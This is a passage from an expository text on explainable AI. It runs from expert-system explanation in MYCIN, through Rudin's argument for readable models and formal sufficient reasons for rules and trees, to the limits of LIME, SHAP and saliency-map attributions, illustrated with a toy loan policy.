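NEOMYCIN addressed strategy instead. In MYCIN, the diagnostic plan was implicit in the order of the rules' clauses. Clancey and his colleagues wrote it out separately as *metarules*, which are rules about what to do next. Hasling and colleagues count 74 of them, organised into 30 tasks such as testing a hypothesis or collecting information. None of them mentions medicine. One metarule has the program pursue any unusual causes of a disease, and comes after the metarule for common causes.

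The program records the tasks it performs and uses this record to fill in general sentences with details of the case. For a question about whether a patient called Mary has a fever, the explanation is that the answer will help determine whether she has an infection, because fever is strongly associated with infection. For a question about whether she has recently been in hospital, the explanation is that a general look at her medical history will round out the diagnostic information. MYCIN could not have produced the second explanation, which is also faithful because the metarules do control the consultation.

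To make the strategy explicit, the builders spent many hours with the people who wrote MYCIN's rules, trying to establish what each clause was for. They also found they had to put all control of the program into metarules, because anything it did another way had no proper explanation. Users still needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate the strategy.

The metarules need explaining too. They have an order and presumably reasons behind them, and in 1983 Hasling and colleagues listed explaining these as future work. Making a strategy more explicit can even make a program less robust. Clancey later gave the example of a maxim to ask general questions before specific ones. If a programmer replaces the maxim with the conditions that make it sensible, such as a hurried doctor and a rare finding, the program needs to know how common each finding is and whether the doctor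 is in a hurry. It may also stop using the maxim in cases where it would have helped.

### Reconstructive explanation

Other researchers stopped trying to turn the trace into a good explanation. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, thought traces were far better suited to engineers maintaining a system than to its users. In their approach, the expert system solves the problem as before. A separate program then uses its own knowledge to work out a path from the facts of the case to the conclusion.

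Wick distinguishes the "line of reasoning" that the system followed from the "line of explanation" that the second program constructs. The second program looks for "plausible connections" between parts of the line of reasoning. If the system's method is too complicated for a particular user, the second program can substitute one that is easier to understand. Wick compares this to how human experts explain their solutions: they remember only part of how they solved a problem, so they fill in the rest from other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks.

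A reconstructed account can be medically correct and easy to follow, but it is a post-hoc explanation rather than a record of what the program did. Its faithfulness needs testing just as it would if a neural network had made the decision. Suppose someone mistypes the tetracycline rule so that it excludes patients under 80 instead of under 8. The trace for a 40-year-old would reveal the mistake immediately. A reconstructive explainer starts with the conclusion that this patient should not have tetracycline, and might well find a plausible reason for it, such as a possible side effect. That explanation would sound better to the patient than the trace, but it would not reveal the error in the program.

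Barzilay and colleagues object on practical grounds that the second program has to repeat much of the first one's reasoning. Their system, the Security Assistant, advises software engineers on how to protect data. It fills in a separate diagram for the explanation while it reasons, so the reasoning doesn't have to be reconstructed afterwards. But the diagram is simpler than the reasoning. When the expert system represents a defence preventing some damage, it connects five things, including where the defence is and what other damage would defeat it, while the diagram connects only the defence and the damage. An engineer who reads that a defence prevents tampering might not learn what would make it fail.

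### Clancey's second thoughts

Ten years after his critique, Clancey still thought the division into support, structure and strategy was sound, but he had changed his mind about support. He had first seen it as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993 he preferred to call it a *design rationale*, an account of why people chose to represent something in a particular way. People can give any number of rationales for or against the same rule, and which ones are good depends on the circumstances. He thought a useful rationale should describe what went wrong when people used the previous version.

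He was similarly critical of his own early enthusiasm. In the 1970s he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but he now wrote that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. He no longer thought that a system could be a "glass box" in itself, because whether people can see into it depends on how they work and what they already understand.

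On this view, many justifications are themselves post-hoc, including those of the physicians who struggled to say why their rules were correct. Such reasons can be wrong even when the rule is sound. In an example Clancey gave in 1983, medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by the phrase "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but the sign is still useful. A program that displayed this slogan as its justification would give a false reason for a good rule, even though its trace was accurate.

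XPLAIN is less open to this criticism because its code was generated from facts and principles that already existed. But people chose those facts, and the tree does not record the evidence for them. If cardiologists changed their minds about potassium, the tree could show which parts of the program depended on the old belief, but nothing in it would suggest that the belief was wrong.

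## Why learned rules can still need explaining

Doctors and programmers wrote MYCIN's rules one at a time, but a program can also learn rules from data. The lender's program, for example, could search the records of past borrowers for conditions that separate the people who repaid from those who didn't. The tetracycline rule that Clancey could not understand had a medical reason behind it, but a learned rule may have been chosen only because it fitted the records.

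Learned rules can take the form of a decision tree, which is a set of branching questions, or a *decision list*, which is a series of rules in a fixed order. In a decision list, the first rule whose conditions hold decides the case, and a default rule covers the rest. The rules in a *decision set* have no order, so several can fire on the same case. A *forest* combines the answers of many trees. In a random forest the trees vote, while in a boosted forest the program adds trees in sequence to correct the errors of earlier ones. All of these models apply explicit rules to named facts, so all can produce a rule trace.

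### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. A post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box perfectly, because it would then be a readable model with the same outputs, and nobody would need the black box. If an explanation disagrees with the black box in 10% of cases, the person reading it may not know whether theirs is one of them.

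Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks this may be a mistake, because a model can imitate another model's outputs while relying on different inputs. COMPAS could be using age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

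The complexity of COMPAS also causes practical trouble. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, and the errors are independent, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could see it at once in a rule list like the following, which a program called CORELS learned from data:

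```
IF       male, aged 18 to 20             THEN arrest
ELSE IF  aged 21 to 23, 2 or 3 priors    THEN arrest
ELSE IF  more than 3 priors              THEN arrest
ELSE     no arrest
```

Here "priors" are past offences, and the prediction covers the next two years. On records from Broward County in Florida, the list had similar rates of each kind of error to COMPAS. CORELS finds the list that minimises

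(fraction of training cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules)

where *λ* is the price of an extra rule. If *λ* is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. Searches like this are very slow in the worst case, but CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. Older methods add conditions one at a time without looking for the best overall model, and Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

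### Whether readable models are less accurate

Many researchers accept black boxes because they expect readable models to make more mistakes. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, still describes the accuracy of rule sets, trees and linear models as often modest or relatively low, particularly on complex tasks. Rudin calls this trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tabular data, where each column already has a clear meaning, such as age or income.

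Rudin cites a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked contestants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Readable models predicted just as well. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

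She also gives a reason to expect readable models to perform well. Limited data usually can't identify one best model, so many different models may fit about equally well. She calls these models the *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This is a conjecture about typical data and may not hold for a particular dataset.

Other comparisons give mixed results. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 classification tasks in drug research, in which forests were slightly more accurate than single trees and rule lists. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. That may be enough for some uses, but in a bail decision the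 remaining few per cent could matter a great deal.

The gap can be larger. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores on a scale from 0 to 1 for seven datasets. Single decision trees scored below the boosted forest XGBoost on all of them, by 0.015 to 0.19. Where the gap was largest, the tree scored 0.448 and XGBoost scored 0.638. The paper was promoting a new kind of readable network, so there was little incentive to tune the trees well, and Rudin had complained that machine learning papers often tune their baselines poorly. Even so, poor tuning is unlikely to explain all of a 0.19 gap.

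Part of the disagreement is about which models count as readable. The model that won a prize in the FICO competition was an *additive model* rather than a set of rules. An additive model calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds additive models competitive with networks on tables, especially small ones, but weaker when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs. A good result for an additive model is therefore weak evidence of how well a short rule list would do.

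Black-box models have also improved. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, found that some recent networks match or beat boosted forests, which had long been the standard choice. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by Rudin and several colleagues, repeated the claim that readable models generally lose no accuracy, but it predates these networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets but did not compare them with a black box. On classification tasks, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would be, so a lender would have to try several.

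On tabular data, the loss of accuracy from using a readable model is often small but sometimes large, and an organisation can find out only by measuring it. One of Rudin's policy proposals would require anyone introducing a black box for a high-stakes decision to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. Her stronger proposal would ban the black box whenever a readable model performed equally well.

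### Sufficient reasons in the loan case

Rudin says readable models "provide their own explanations". Critics who work on logic have tested this by comparing the rules or branches a model displays with the shortest reasons that guarantee its answer.

Suppose a model *κ* gives the output *c* for a case whose inputs have the values *v*. A set *X* of inputs is sufficient if

for every possible case *x*: if *x<sub>i</sub>* = *v<sub>i</sub>* for all *i* in *X*, then *κ*(*x*) = *c*

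A set of inputs *X* is sufficient if, while those inputs keep their present values, changing the other inputs cannot change the answer. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set from which no input can be removed and still leave the set sufficient. It is "smallest" only in this sense, since one case can have several abductive explanations of different sizes.

The lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, and anyone who has both a stable income and no past default. The first applicant has all three advantages. With the guarantor fixed, the lender approves all four combinations of the other two facts, so {guarantor} is sufficient. It is also minimal, because with nothing fixed the lender refuses some people. The set {income, no default} is sufficient too. It is also minimal, because if either fact is no longer fixed, the lender refuses some people without a guarantor.

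*SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) uses an abstract example with the same structure to show how such reasons relate to changes in the decision. Reversing an approval requires breaking every sufficient reason for it. This applicant would have to lose the guarantor and either lose the income or acquire a default. The applicant's rule trace left out the guarantor, but the abductive explanations include it, and they don't depend on the order of the rules.

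### Paths longer than their reasons

A second applicant has a stable income, a past default and a guarantor. A program that learned the lender's policy as a decision tree might have produced this:

```
Stable income?
   yes: Past default?
           no:  APPROVE
           yes: Guarantor?
                   yes: APPROVE    <- this applicant
                   no:  REFUSE
   no:  Guarantor?
           yes: APPROVE
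           no:  REFUSE
```

The applicant's path has three conditions, but having a guarantor is enough for approval. Someone who reads the path as a list of reasons might think that the default counted in the applicant's favour. The lender's original two-rule program would have explained the decision better. Its first rule would have failed because of the default, and its second would have fired on the guarantor alone.

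Testing for a guarantor first would shorten this path but add an unnecessary condition to another. The path for an applicant with a stable income, no default and no guarantor would then list the missing guarantor among the reasons for approval. Every tree for this policy has at least one path with an unnecessary condition, whatever the order of its tests.

The excess can be much greater. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, consider a rule that gives a positive answer if any one of *m* conditions holds. A tree has to test the conditions one at a time, and it can stop once one holds. Somebody's path will consist of *m* − 1 negative results followed by a positive one, whatever the order of the tests. With 20 conditions, that path is 20 steps long, although the last step is a sufficient reason by itself. The other 19 are on the path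 because the tree tests those conditions first.

In practice, the paths in learned decision trees often include unnecessary conditions. Izza and colleagues used a commercial tool designed to learn readable trees and limited it to six questions per path. On a lending dataset, 73% of the tree's paths included at least one unnecessary condition, and on those paths an average of 25% of the conditions were unnecessary. On a dataset about cars, 86% of the paths included unnecessary conditions, while on one about handwritten digits none did. Even in published examples of trees that other researchers had optimised to be small, between 55% and 75% of the paths included unnecessary conditions.

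A program can easily remove these extra conditions. Both branches that end in refusal require that the applicant have no guarantor. The second applicant has one, which rules out both branches, so the program can drop the conditions on income and default. In general, it drops conditions one at a time for as long as those that remain still rule out every branch with a different answer. This takes milliseconds. Finding the shortest possible reason is much harder, but a reader may be satisfied with any reason that contains nothing superfluous.

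*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) concludes that decision trees should not serve as explanations and need explaining themselves. One of its arguments is that unnecessary conditions draw attention to facts that made no difference. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, argue similarly about readable models in general. The criticism is strongest when the reader sees only the path. Someone who saw the whole loan tree could soon work out that a guarantor is always enough, though few people could do this with a tree of 60 branches.

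The program checked the income and the default before it reached the guarantor. The shortened reason no longer records that sequence, so an engineer who suspects a bug still needs the full path. The reason is a post-hoc explanation, but an unusually reliable one, because it comes with a proof that the answer could not have been different.

### Hidden conditions in decision lists

Unlike a path in a decision tree, a rule in a decision list doesn't include every condition that led to its decision, because it applies only if no earlier rule fired. The default rule has no conditions of its own. For example, the CORELS list predicts no arrest for a woman of 30 with one prior offence, and the trace would show only that no rule had fired. Working through the three rules gives two minimal reasons, {age, number of priors} and {sex, number of priors}. Neither is obvious from the list, even though it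 is only four lines long.

Finding a minimal reason can be extremely hard for longer lists. To see why, take a small logic puzzle: find values for *a*, *b* and *c* that satisfy both "*a* or *b*" and "not *a*, or *c*". Each requirement can become a rule that fires when someone violates it:

```
IF       not a and not b   THEN refuse
ELSE IF  a and not c       THEN refuse
ELSE     approve
```

The list approves exactly the solutions to the puzzle. Any puzzle of this kind can become a list in the same way. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva use this construction to show that even deciding whether a list can ever give a particular answer is as hard as solving such puzzles.

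A minimal reason for any one of the list's refusals shows whether the puzzle has a solution. If the puzzle has no solution, the list refuses every case, so the minimal reason is the empty set. If there is a solution, the reason must contain at least one input. A fast method for finding minimal reasons would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether any puzzle has a solution. Telling whether a puzzle has a solution is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, and no known method is fast on every instance of it. Computer scientists call problems at least this hard *NP-hard*.

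The worst case may be rare. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used the standard CN2 algorithm to learn decision lists from 72 datasets, producing lists of between 6 and 2,055 rules. They then used a SAT solver, a program built for this kind of logical problem, to find every minimal reason for every case. It finished each list within the half-hour limit, and finding a single reason took negligible time. A computer can evidently explain the lists that people use, but a person often can't do so by hand, and the appeal of readable models was that people could follow them unaided.

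### Rules that disagree

Decision sets have a different weakness because their rules have no order. Two rules with opposite conclusions can fire on the same case, which Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, call *negative overlap*. The program then needs another method, such as a vote, to choose an answer. A rule on the winning side is then not a sufficient reason, because another case could meet its conditions and get the opposite answer.

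They illustrate the problem with an artificial set of four rules:

```
R1: salary > 0, size not 140, age > 10,
    colour blue, weight > 80             -> 1
R2: salary > 0, size = 140               -> 1
R3: salary > 0, weight > 90              -> 1
R4: size > 120, weight < 85              -> 0
```

There is also some background knowledge, for instance that people have a salary if and only if they are at least 18. Two rules overlap exactly when some possible case meets the conditions of both. If *L<sub>i</sub>* and *L<sub>j</sub>* are the rules' conditions and *B* is the background knowledge, the test is whether

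*B* ∧ *L<sub>i</sub>* ∧ *L<sub>j</sub>*

is satisfiable, which is a question for a SAT solver. R1 and R4 overlap. A blue case with a salary, an age of 30, a size of 130 and a weight of 82 fires both, and the rules give opposite answers. R3 and R4 can't overlap, since no weight is both above 90 and below 85. The solver knows this only because *B* includes the fact that any weight above 90 is also at least 85.

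R1 also contains two unnecessary conditions. Anyone with a salary is at least 18, so there is no need to check that they are over 10. The condition that the size is not 140 is unnecessary because another rule, R2, gives the same answer when the size is 140.

Siala and colleagues prove that if a set has no negative overlap and no unnecessary conditions, and its conditions each fix an input to one value, the rule that fires is itself an abductive explanation. A person could then read the reason directly from the rule. They tested whether common software produces rules like this, and mostly it doesn't:

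| Tool | What it learns | Main problem found |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | decision sets | about 50% of pairs of rules with different conclusions overlapped |
| Boomer | boosted rules | 99% of such pairs overlapped |
| scikit-learn | classification trees | on average, 33% of conditions were unnecessary because of other branches |
| Interpretable AI | optimised classification trees | 10% of conditions were unnecessary for the same reason, in the trees affected |

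All 175 scikit-learn trees that the analysis could finish had the problem, so the scikit-learn figure covers all of them. Trees cannot have negative overlap, because each case follows only one path. The rules from Orange and Boomer had hardly any unnecessary conditions, but none of the four tools reliably avoided both faults.

Boomer's result comes from its design. Like a boosted forest, it improves accuracy by combining many weak rules that often conflict. This overlap helps make its predictions accurate but also makes its individual rules poor explanations, so in this case there is a trade-off between accuracy and explanation.

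### How large a readable trace can be

A forest's trace can explain little even though every step is explicit. If a forest has 500 trees and each path has six questions, the trace for one case contains 3,000 conditions, many of them repeated or supporting opposite predictions. Rudin classes forests with deep networks as complex models. Analysts commonly explain forests the way they explain networks, by scoring each input, for instance with *Shapley values*.

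The number of steps at which a trace becomes unreadable is harder to determine. Rudin cites a classic psychological estimate that people can keep seven things in mind at once, give or take two. By that standard, the CORELS list is easily short enough, and a path of 20 conditions is too long. But the estimate concerns memory, and people can follow a longer argument on paper if each step depends on only a few others. Finding out how long an argument they can follow requires experiments with readers.

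Individual decisions by a large model can still have short explanations. Rudin imagines a lender with hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, each a combination of a few facts. Any one ground is enough for refusal, so a rejected applicant needs to see only one that applies, such as a recent missed payment together with a high proportion of missed payments. Explaining an approval would be much harder, since the lender would have to show that none of the hundreds of grounds applied.

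Removing unnecessary conditions from an explanation doesn't always make it short enough to keep in mind. In Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's experiments, the average length of a minimal reason, which contains only necessary conditions, ranged from 1 to 15.8 conditions, depending on the data.

A short reason can depend on a proof so long that nobody would read it line by line. To show that two conditions are enough in a long decision list, a SAT solver has to prove that no case meeting them could get a different answer. The formulas in these experiments contained up to 3,932,987 requirements, partly because the researchers chose a bulky way of writing them to test the solver. A loan applicant could read the two conditions but would have to rely on a computer to confirm that they were enough.

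## Explaining a network by scoring its inputs

A deep network has no rules or branches to display, so people usually explain one of its decisions by feature attribution, which scores each input. The popular methods LIME and SHAP need only the model's outputs, so they also work on decision forests and on any system that accepts queries, even if its internals are hidden. Saliency maps, a third method, require access to the network itself. All three methods are post-hoc, so someone has to test whether their scores faithfully reflect how the model made its decision.

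### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. To explain a decision, LIME makes many altered copies of the input and records the model's output for each one. It then fits a linear model (a weighted sum of the input's features) to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most. Each feature's weight is its score. The linear model is a surrogate that only has to be accurate near the original input.

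Take the first applicant for the toy loan, who has all three advantages, and count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Only eight copies are possible. If each changed fact halves a copy's weight, the best-fitting sum is

4/27 + (2/9)*S* + (2/9)*N* + (5/9)*G*

where *S*, *N* and *G* are 1 if the applicant has a stable income, no default and a guarantor. For this applicant it comes to about 1.15, although the lender's output is 1, because a weighted sum cannot reproduce the loan rule's mixture of "and" and "or". The scores also depend on how LIME measures closeness. If all eight copies count equally, they become 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4.

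### SHAP and the toy loan

Lundberg and Lee published SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, in 2017. It uses a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Before anything is known about an applicant, the best estimate of the output is its average over all applicants. SHAP then reveals the applicant's facts one at a time and credits each fact with the change it makes to the average. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every order. The score of input *i* is

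*φ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*A*</sub> [|*A*|! (*n* − |*A*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*A* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*A*)]

where *n* is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set *A* of inputs that excludes *i*. The value *v*(*A*) is the average output when the inputs in *A* keep this applicant's values and the rest vary. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *A* come before *i*.

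Suppose each fact in the loan example is true of half of applicants, independently of the others. The lender approves five of the eight kinds of applicant, so the average starts at 5/8. Among applicants with a stable income it approves three quarters, so revealing the income first adds 1/8. The six orders give these credits:

| Order of revealing | Income | No default | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
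| income, no default, guarantor | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| income, guarantor, no default | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| no default, income, guarantor | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| no default, guarantor, income | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| guarantor, income, no default | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| guarantor, no default, income | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| **Average (the SHAP score)** | **1/12** | **1/12** | **5/24** |

The scores add up to 3/8, which is the gap between the average of 5/8 and this applicant's output of 1.

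The applicant learns that all three facts helped and that the guarantor helped most. This improves on the rule trace, which omitted the guarantor. But the scores do not show that the guarantor would have been enough alone, or that a stable income helps only together with a clean record. Losing any one of the three would also leave the loan approved, though the applicant might conclude from the scores that losing the guarantor would do the most harm.

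The scores also depend on the other applicants. If nine in ten of them had a stable income, this applicant's score for income would fall from 1/12 to 1/60, and the score for no default would rise from 1/12 to 7/60, even though the rule and the applicant would be the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes the choice of comparison cases in its checklist of what to report with the scores. The checklist also includes the unit scored, since a score for a pixel is not comparable with a score for a patch of an image.

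Three facts have only eight subsets, but 30 inputs have about a billion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that exact scores are NP-hard to compute in general, so the widely used KernelSHAP samples some of the subsets and estimates the scores by regression. The estimates can be poor. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the SHAP software's scores with exact scores on 3,200 cases from six small datasets and found that the software ranked the inputs correctly in only 113.

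*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes upper and lower limits that provably contain an input's exact score. The program groups sets of inputs by their members and calculates how much the input being scored could add within each group. It then splits the groups until the limits are as close as the user wants. This method handles far larger problems than going through every set, although the time can still grow exponentially in the worst case. The score still means the same thing, so a better calculation wouldn't help the loan applicant understand the decision any better.

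### Saliency maps of randomised networks

A *saliency map* colours an image to show which pixels mattered. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for a label such as "bird" would change if a pixel changed very slightly. The many variants include Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backward through the network.

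People often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests that don't rely on appearance. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. A map that explains the network should change a great deal as its weights are replaced. Maps from plain gradients did, but maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a network.

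The bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients maps after the researchers had randomised many layers. But when they kept the plus or minus sign of each score, the ranking of the pixels stopped resembling the original almost at once, a change that a person looking at the maps could easily have missed.

The other test used networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could learn only by memorising each image. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, even though the digit's shape did not predict its label.

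Later work partly defended the methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified produce different maps when the weights are randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the result depends on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, even guided backpropagation picked out the right object and gave a different map for a random network. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing it is also weak evidence for a method, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the network uses them.

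### Disagreement between methods and between models

An analyst who tries several methods may get conflicting explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on eight models and four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. In interviews, 84% of participants said they had encountered this problem in their daily work, and the researchers found no principled way that people resolved it.

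*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more. Analysts would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Some disagreement is also legitimate, because the methods measure different things. A gradient measures how tiny changes to one image affect the network's output, while SHAP compares a case with a whole population.

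Even a single method can give different answers if the developer retrains the model. Suppose a lender records both salary and monthly bank deposits, which rise and fall together. One training run may produce a network that relies on salary, and the next may produce an equally accurate one that relies on deposits. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated like this, no ranking can put every input in order, be faithful to each model and stay the same after retraining. Retraining changed the most important input in 68% of 77 public datasets.

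The paper proposes averaging the scores over many trained models, which gives stable results but leaves salary and deposits tied. This is sensible for a researcher who wants to know what predicts default. But when an applicant is rejected, one particular network made the decision, and the average may not describe that network. An auditor needs that network, just as an auditor of MYCIN needed the rules it had at the time of its decision.

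### Models built to look innocent

LIME and SHAP explain a model by running it on artificial cases, many of which don't resemble anything in the real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that detects the artificial cases and gives unbiased outputs on them, while discriminating against real people.

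For example, suppose that everyone in one ethnic group lives in the east of a town and everyone else lives in the west, with half the applicants in each. A lender's program decides by ethnic group when an applicant's group and district fit this pattern, and by district when they don't. Every real applicant fits the pattern, so the program decides every real case by ethnic group. SHAP also tests the program on invented applicants who belong to one group but live in the other's district. From the results, it calculates a score of 0 for ethnic group and attributes the decisions entirely to district.

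In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If real data occupy only a narrow part of the possible inputs, someone can adjust a model's behaviour elsewhere to produce the desired SHAP scores without changing its predictions on real cases. They also cite research showing that such explanations are hard to audit afterwards.

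*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of attack. An auditor who could read the program's code would have a better defence, because they could find the test for unusual cases there. In a deep network, the same behaviour could be spread across thousands of weights.

### What a score implies about changing an input

A person who is refused a loan may take a positive score for income to mean that a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference can be no better than a guess.

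Their theorem covers methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. It is *linear* if, for an additive model, each score depends only on that input's own contribution. With a single input, completeness alone settles the score:

score = *f*(*x*) − average of *f*

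This number indicates whether the output is above average, but not whether it would rise or fall, which is what the applicant wants to know.

The proof starts with any behaviour of the model near the applicant, then changes the model's behaviour far from the applicant until the average produces any desired score. Income can therefore receive the same score in two networks, even though more income would help the applicant in one and hurt in the other. No rule for interpreting the score can distinguish these two networks. In general, the probability of recognising the first kind of network and the probability of recognising the second add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than a coin toss.

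Worst cases may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and tested whether one could tell from the scores if raising an input would raise the output, and which inputs the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

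Günther and colleagues use a weaker standard, calling an explanation informative if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions on other cases that the model's answer alone leaves possible. SHAP does not meet even this standard for decision trees of unlimited depth, and gradients do not meet it for smooth functions in general. Both meet it when the model is known to be simple enough, for example because a tree has limited depth or a network's gradient cannot change quickly. Developers could therefore make these explanations more informative by publishing evidence of how stable the model is near the case being explained.

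One of their results favours rules. An *anchor* is a rule that covers the case, together with the proportion of cases it covers that get the same answer. For trees of unlimited depth, an anchor that holds for 99% of the cases it covers is uninformative in this sense, because the exceptions could be anywhere. One that holds for 100% is informative, because the reader knows the answer for every case it covers. Such an anchor states a sufficient reason like those in the loan example.

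### Irrelevant inputs with high scores

Huang and Marques-Silva tested SHAP against abductive explanations, the minimal sets of inputs that guarantee an answer. They call an input relevant if it appears in at least one of these sets and irrelevant otherwise. They found cases in which SHAP gave an irrelevant input a nonzero score, and others in which it gave a relevant input a score of 0.

The loan example shows a mild case of SHAP giving scores to irrelevant facts. The second applicant has a stable income, a past default and a guarantor, and the only abductive explanation of the approval is {guarantor}. SHAP gives 1/24 to income, −1/12 to the default and 5/12 to the guarantor. It correctly ranks the guarantor first, but it also gives nonzero scores to the other two facts, although neither could affect the decision while the guarantor remains.

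Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, discuss a more serious one. Consider a model with two inputs:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

In the case to be explained, both inputs are 1. Input 1 determines the output by itself, so input 2 makes no difference. If SHAP reveals input 1 first, the average output rises from 3/4 to 1. If it reveals input 1 second, the average falls from 5/4 to 1. The changes of +1/4 and −1/4 cancel, so input 1 gets a lower score than input 2, 0 compared with 1/4, even though it decides the output.

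SHAP's defenders can reply that the scores correctly measure something else, namely how far learning each input's value moves the expected output. Learning input 2 does move it if input 1 is not yet known. But many people read a score of 0 as "this had no effect". Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that treated entry criteria with scores near 0 as having no effect on the trial's measure of survival. That reading would be wrong for the table above, where changing input 1 is the only way to change the output.

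It is less clear how often Shapley values rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant input can even have the largest score. Both proofs construct particular functions, and the 2023 paper leaves the distribution of such functions to future research.

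The same researchers propose a repair in *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025). It keeps the averaging over orders but replaces the average output with a value that is, in effect, 1 if fixing a set of inputs guarantees the answer and 0 if it doesn't. In the table, input 1 then scores 1 and input 2 scores 0. For the first loan applicant, the guarantor scores 2/3 and each of the other facts scores 1/6. For the second, the guarantor gets the whole score.

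The corrected scores better show what secured the loan. But they are never negative, so they cannot show that the second applicant's default counted against that applicant. To compute them, a program must also check whether sets of inputs guarantee the answer, which is difficult when the model is a deep network.

### Finding bugs and leaked data

Most of these failures matter less to an engineer than to a rejected applicant. Suppose a lender's training data accidentally include a column recording whether the lender passed the account to a debt collector. Since this happens only after a default, a network would learn to rely on the column and do very well in tests, then fail on new applicants. An engineer who saw a high score for that column could remove it and retrain the network to see what happened. The score only needs to suggest something worth checking, and a false alarm does little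 harm. Günther and colleagues also think uninformative explanations may not be a big problem in debugging, unlike in safety or legal settings. But a method that ignores the model's weights would still be useless for debugging.

Some attribution methods are guaranteed to answer certain questions correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether a small enough change to an input would affect the output, which SHAP cannot do in general. For additive models, SHAP returns exactly how far each input's contribution is above or below its average.

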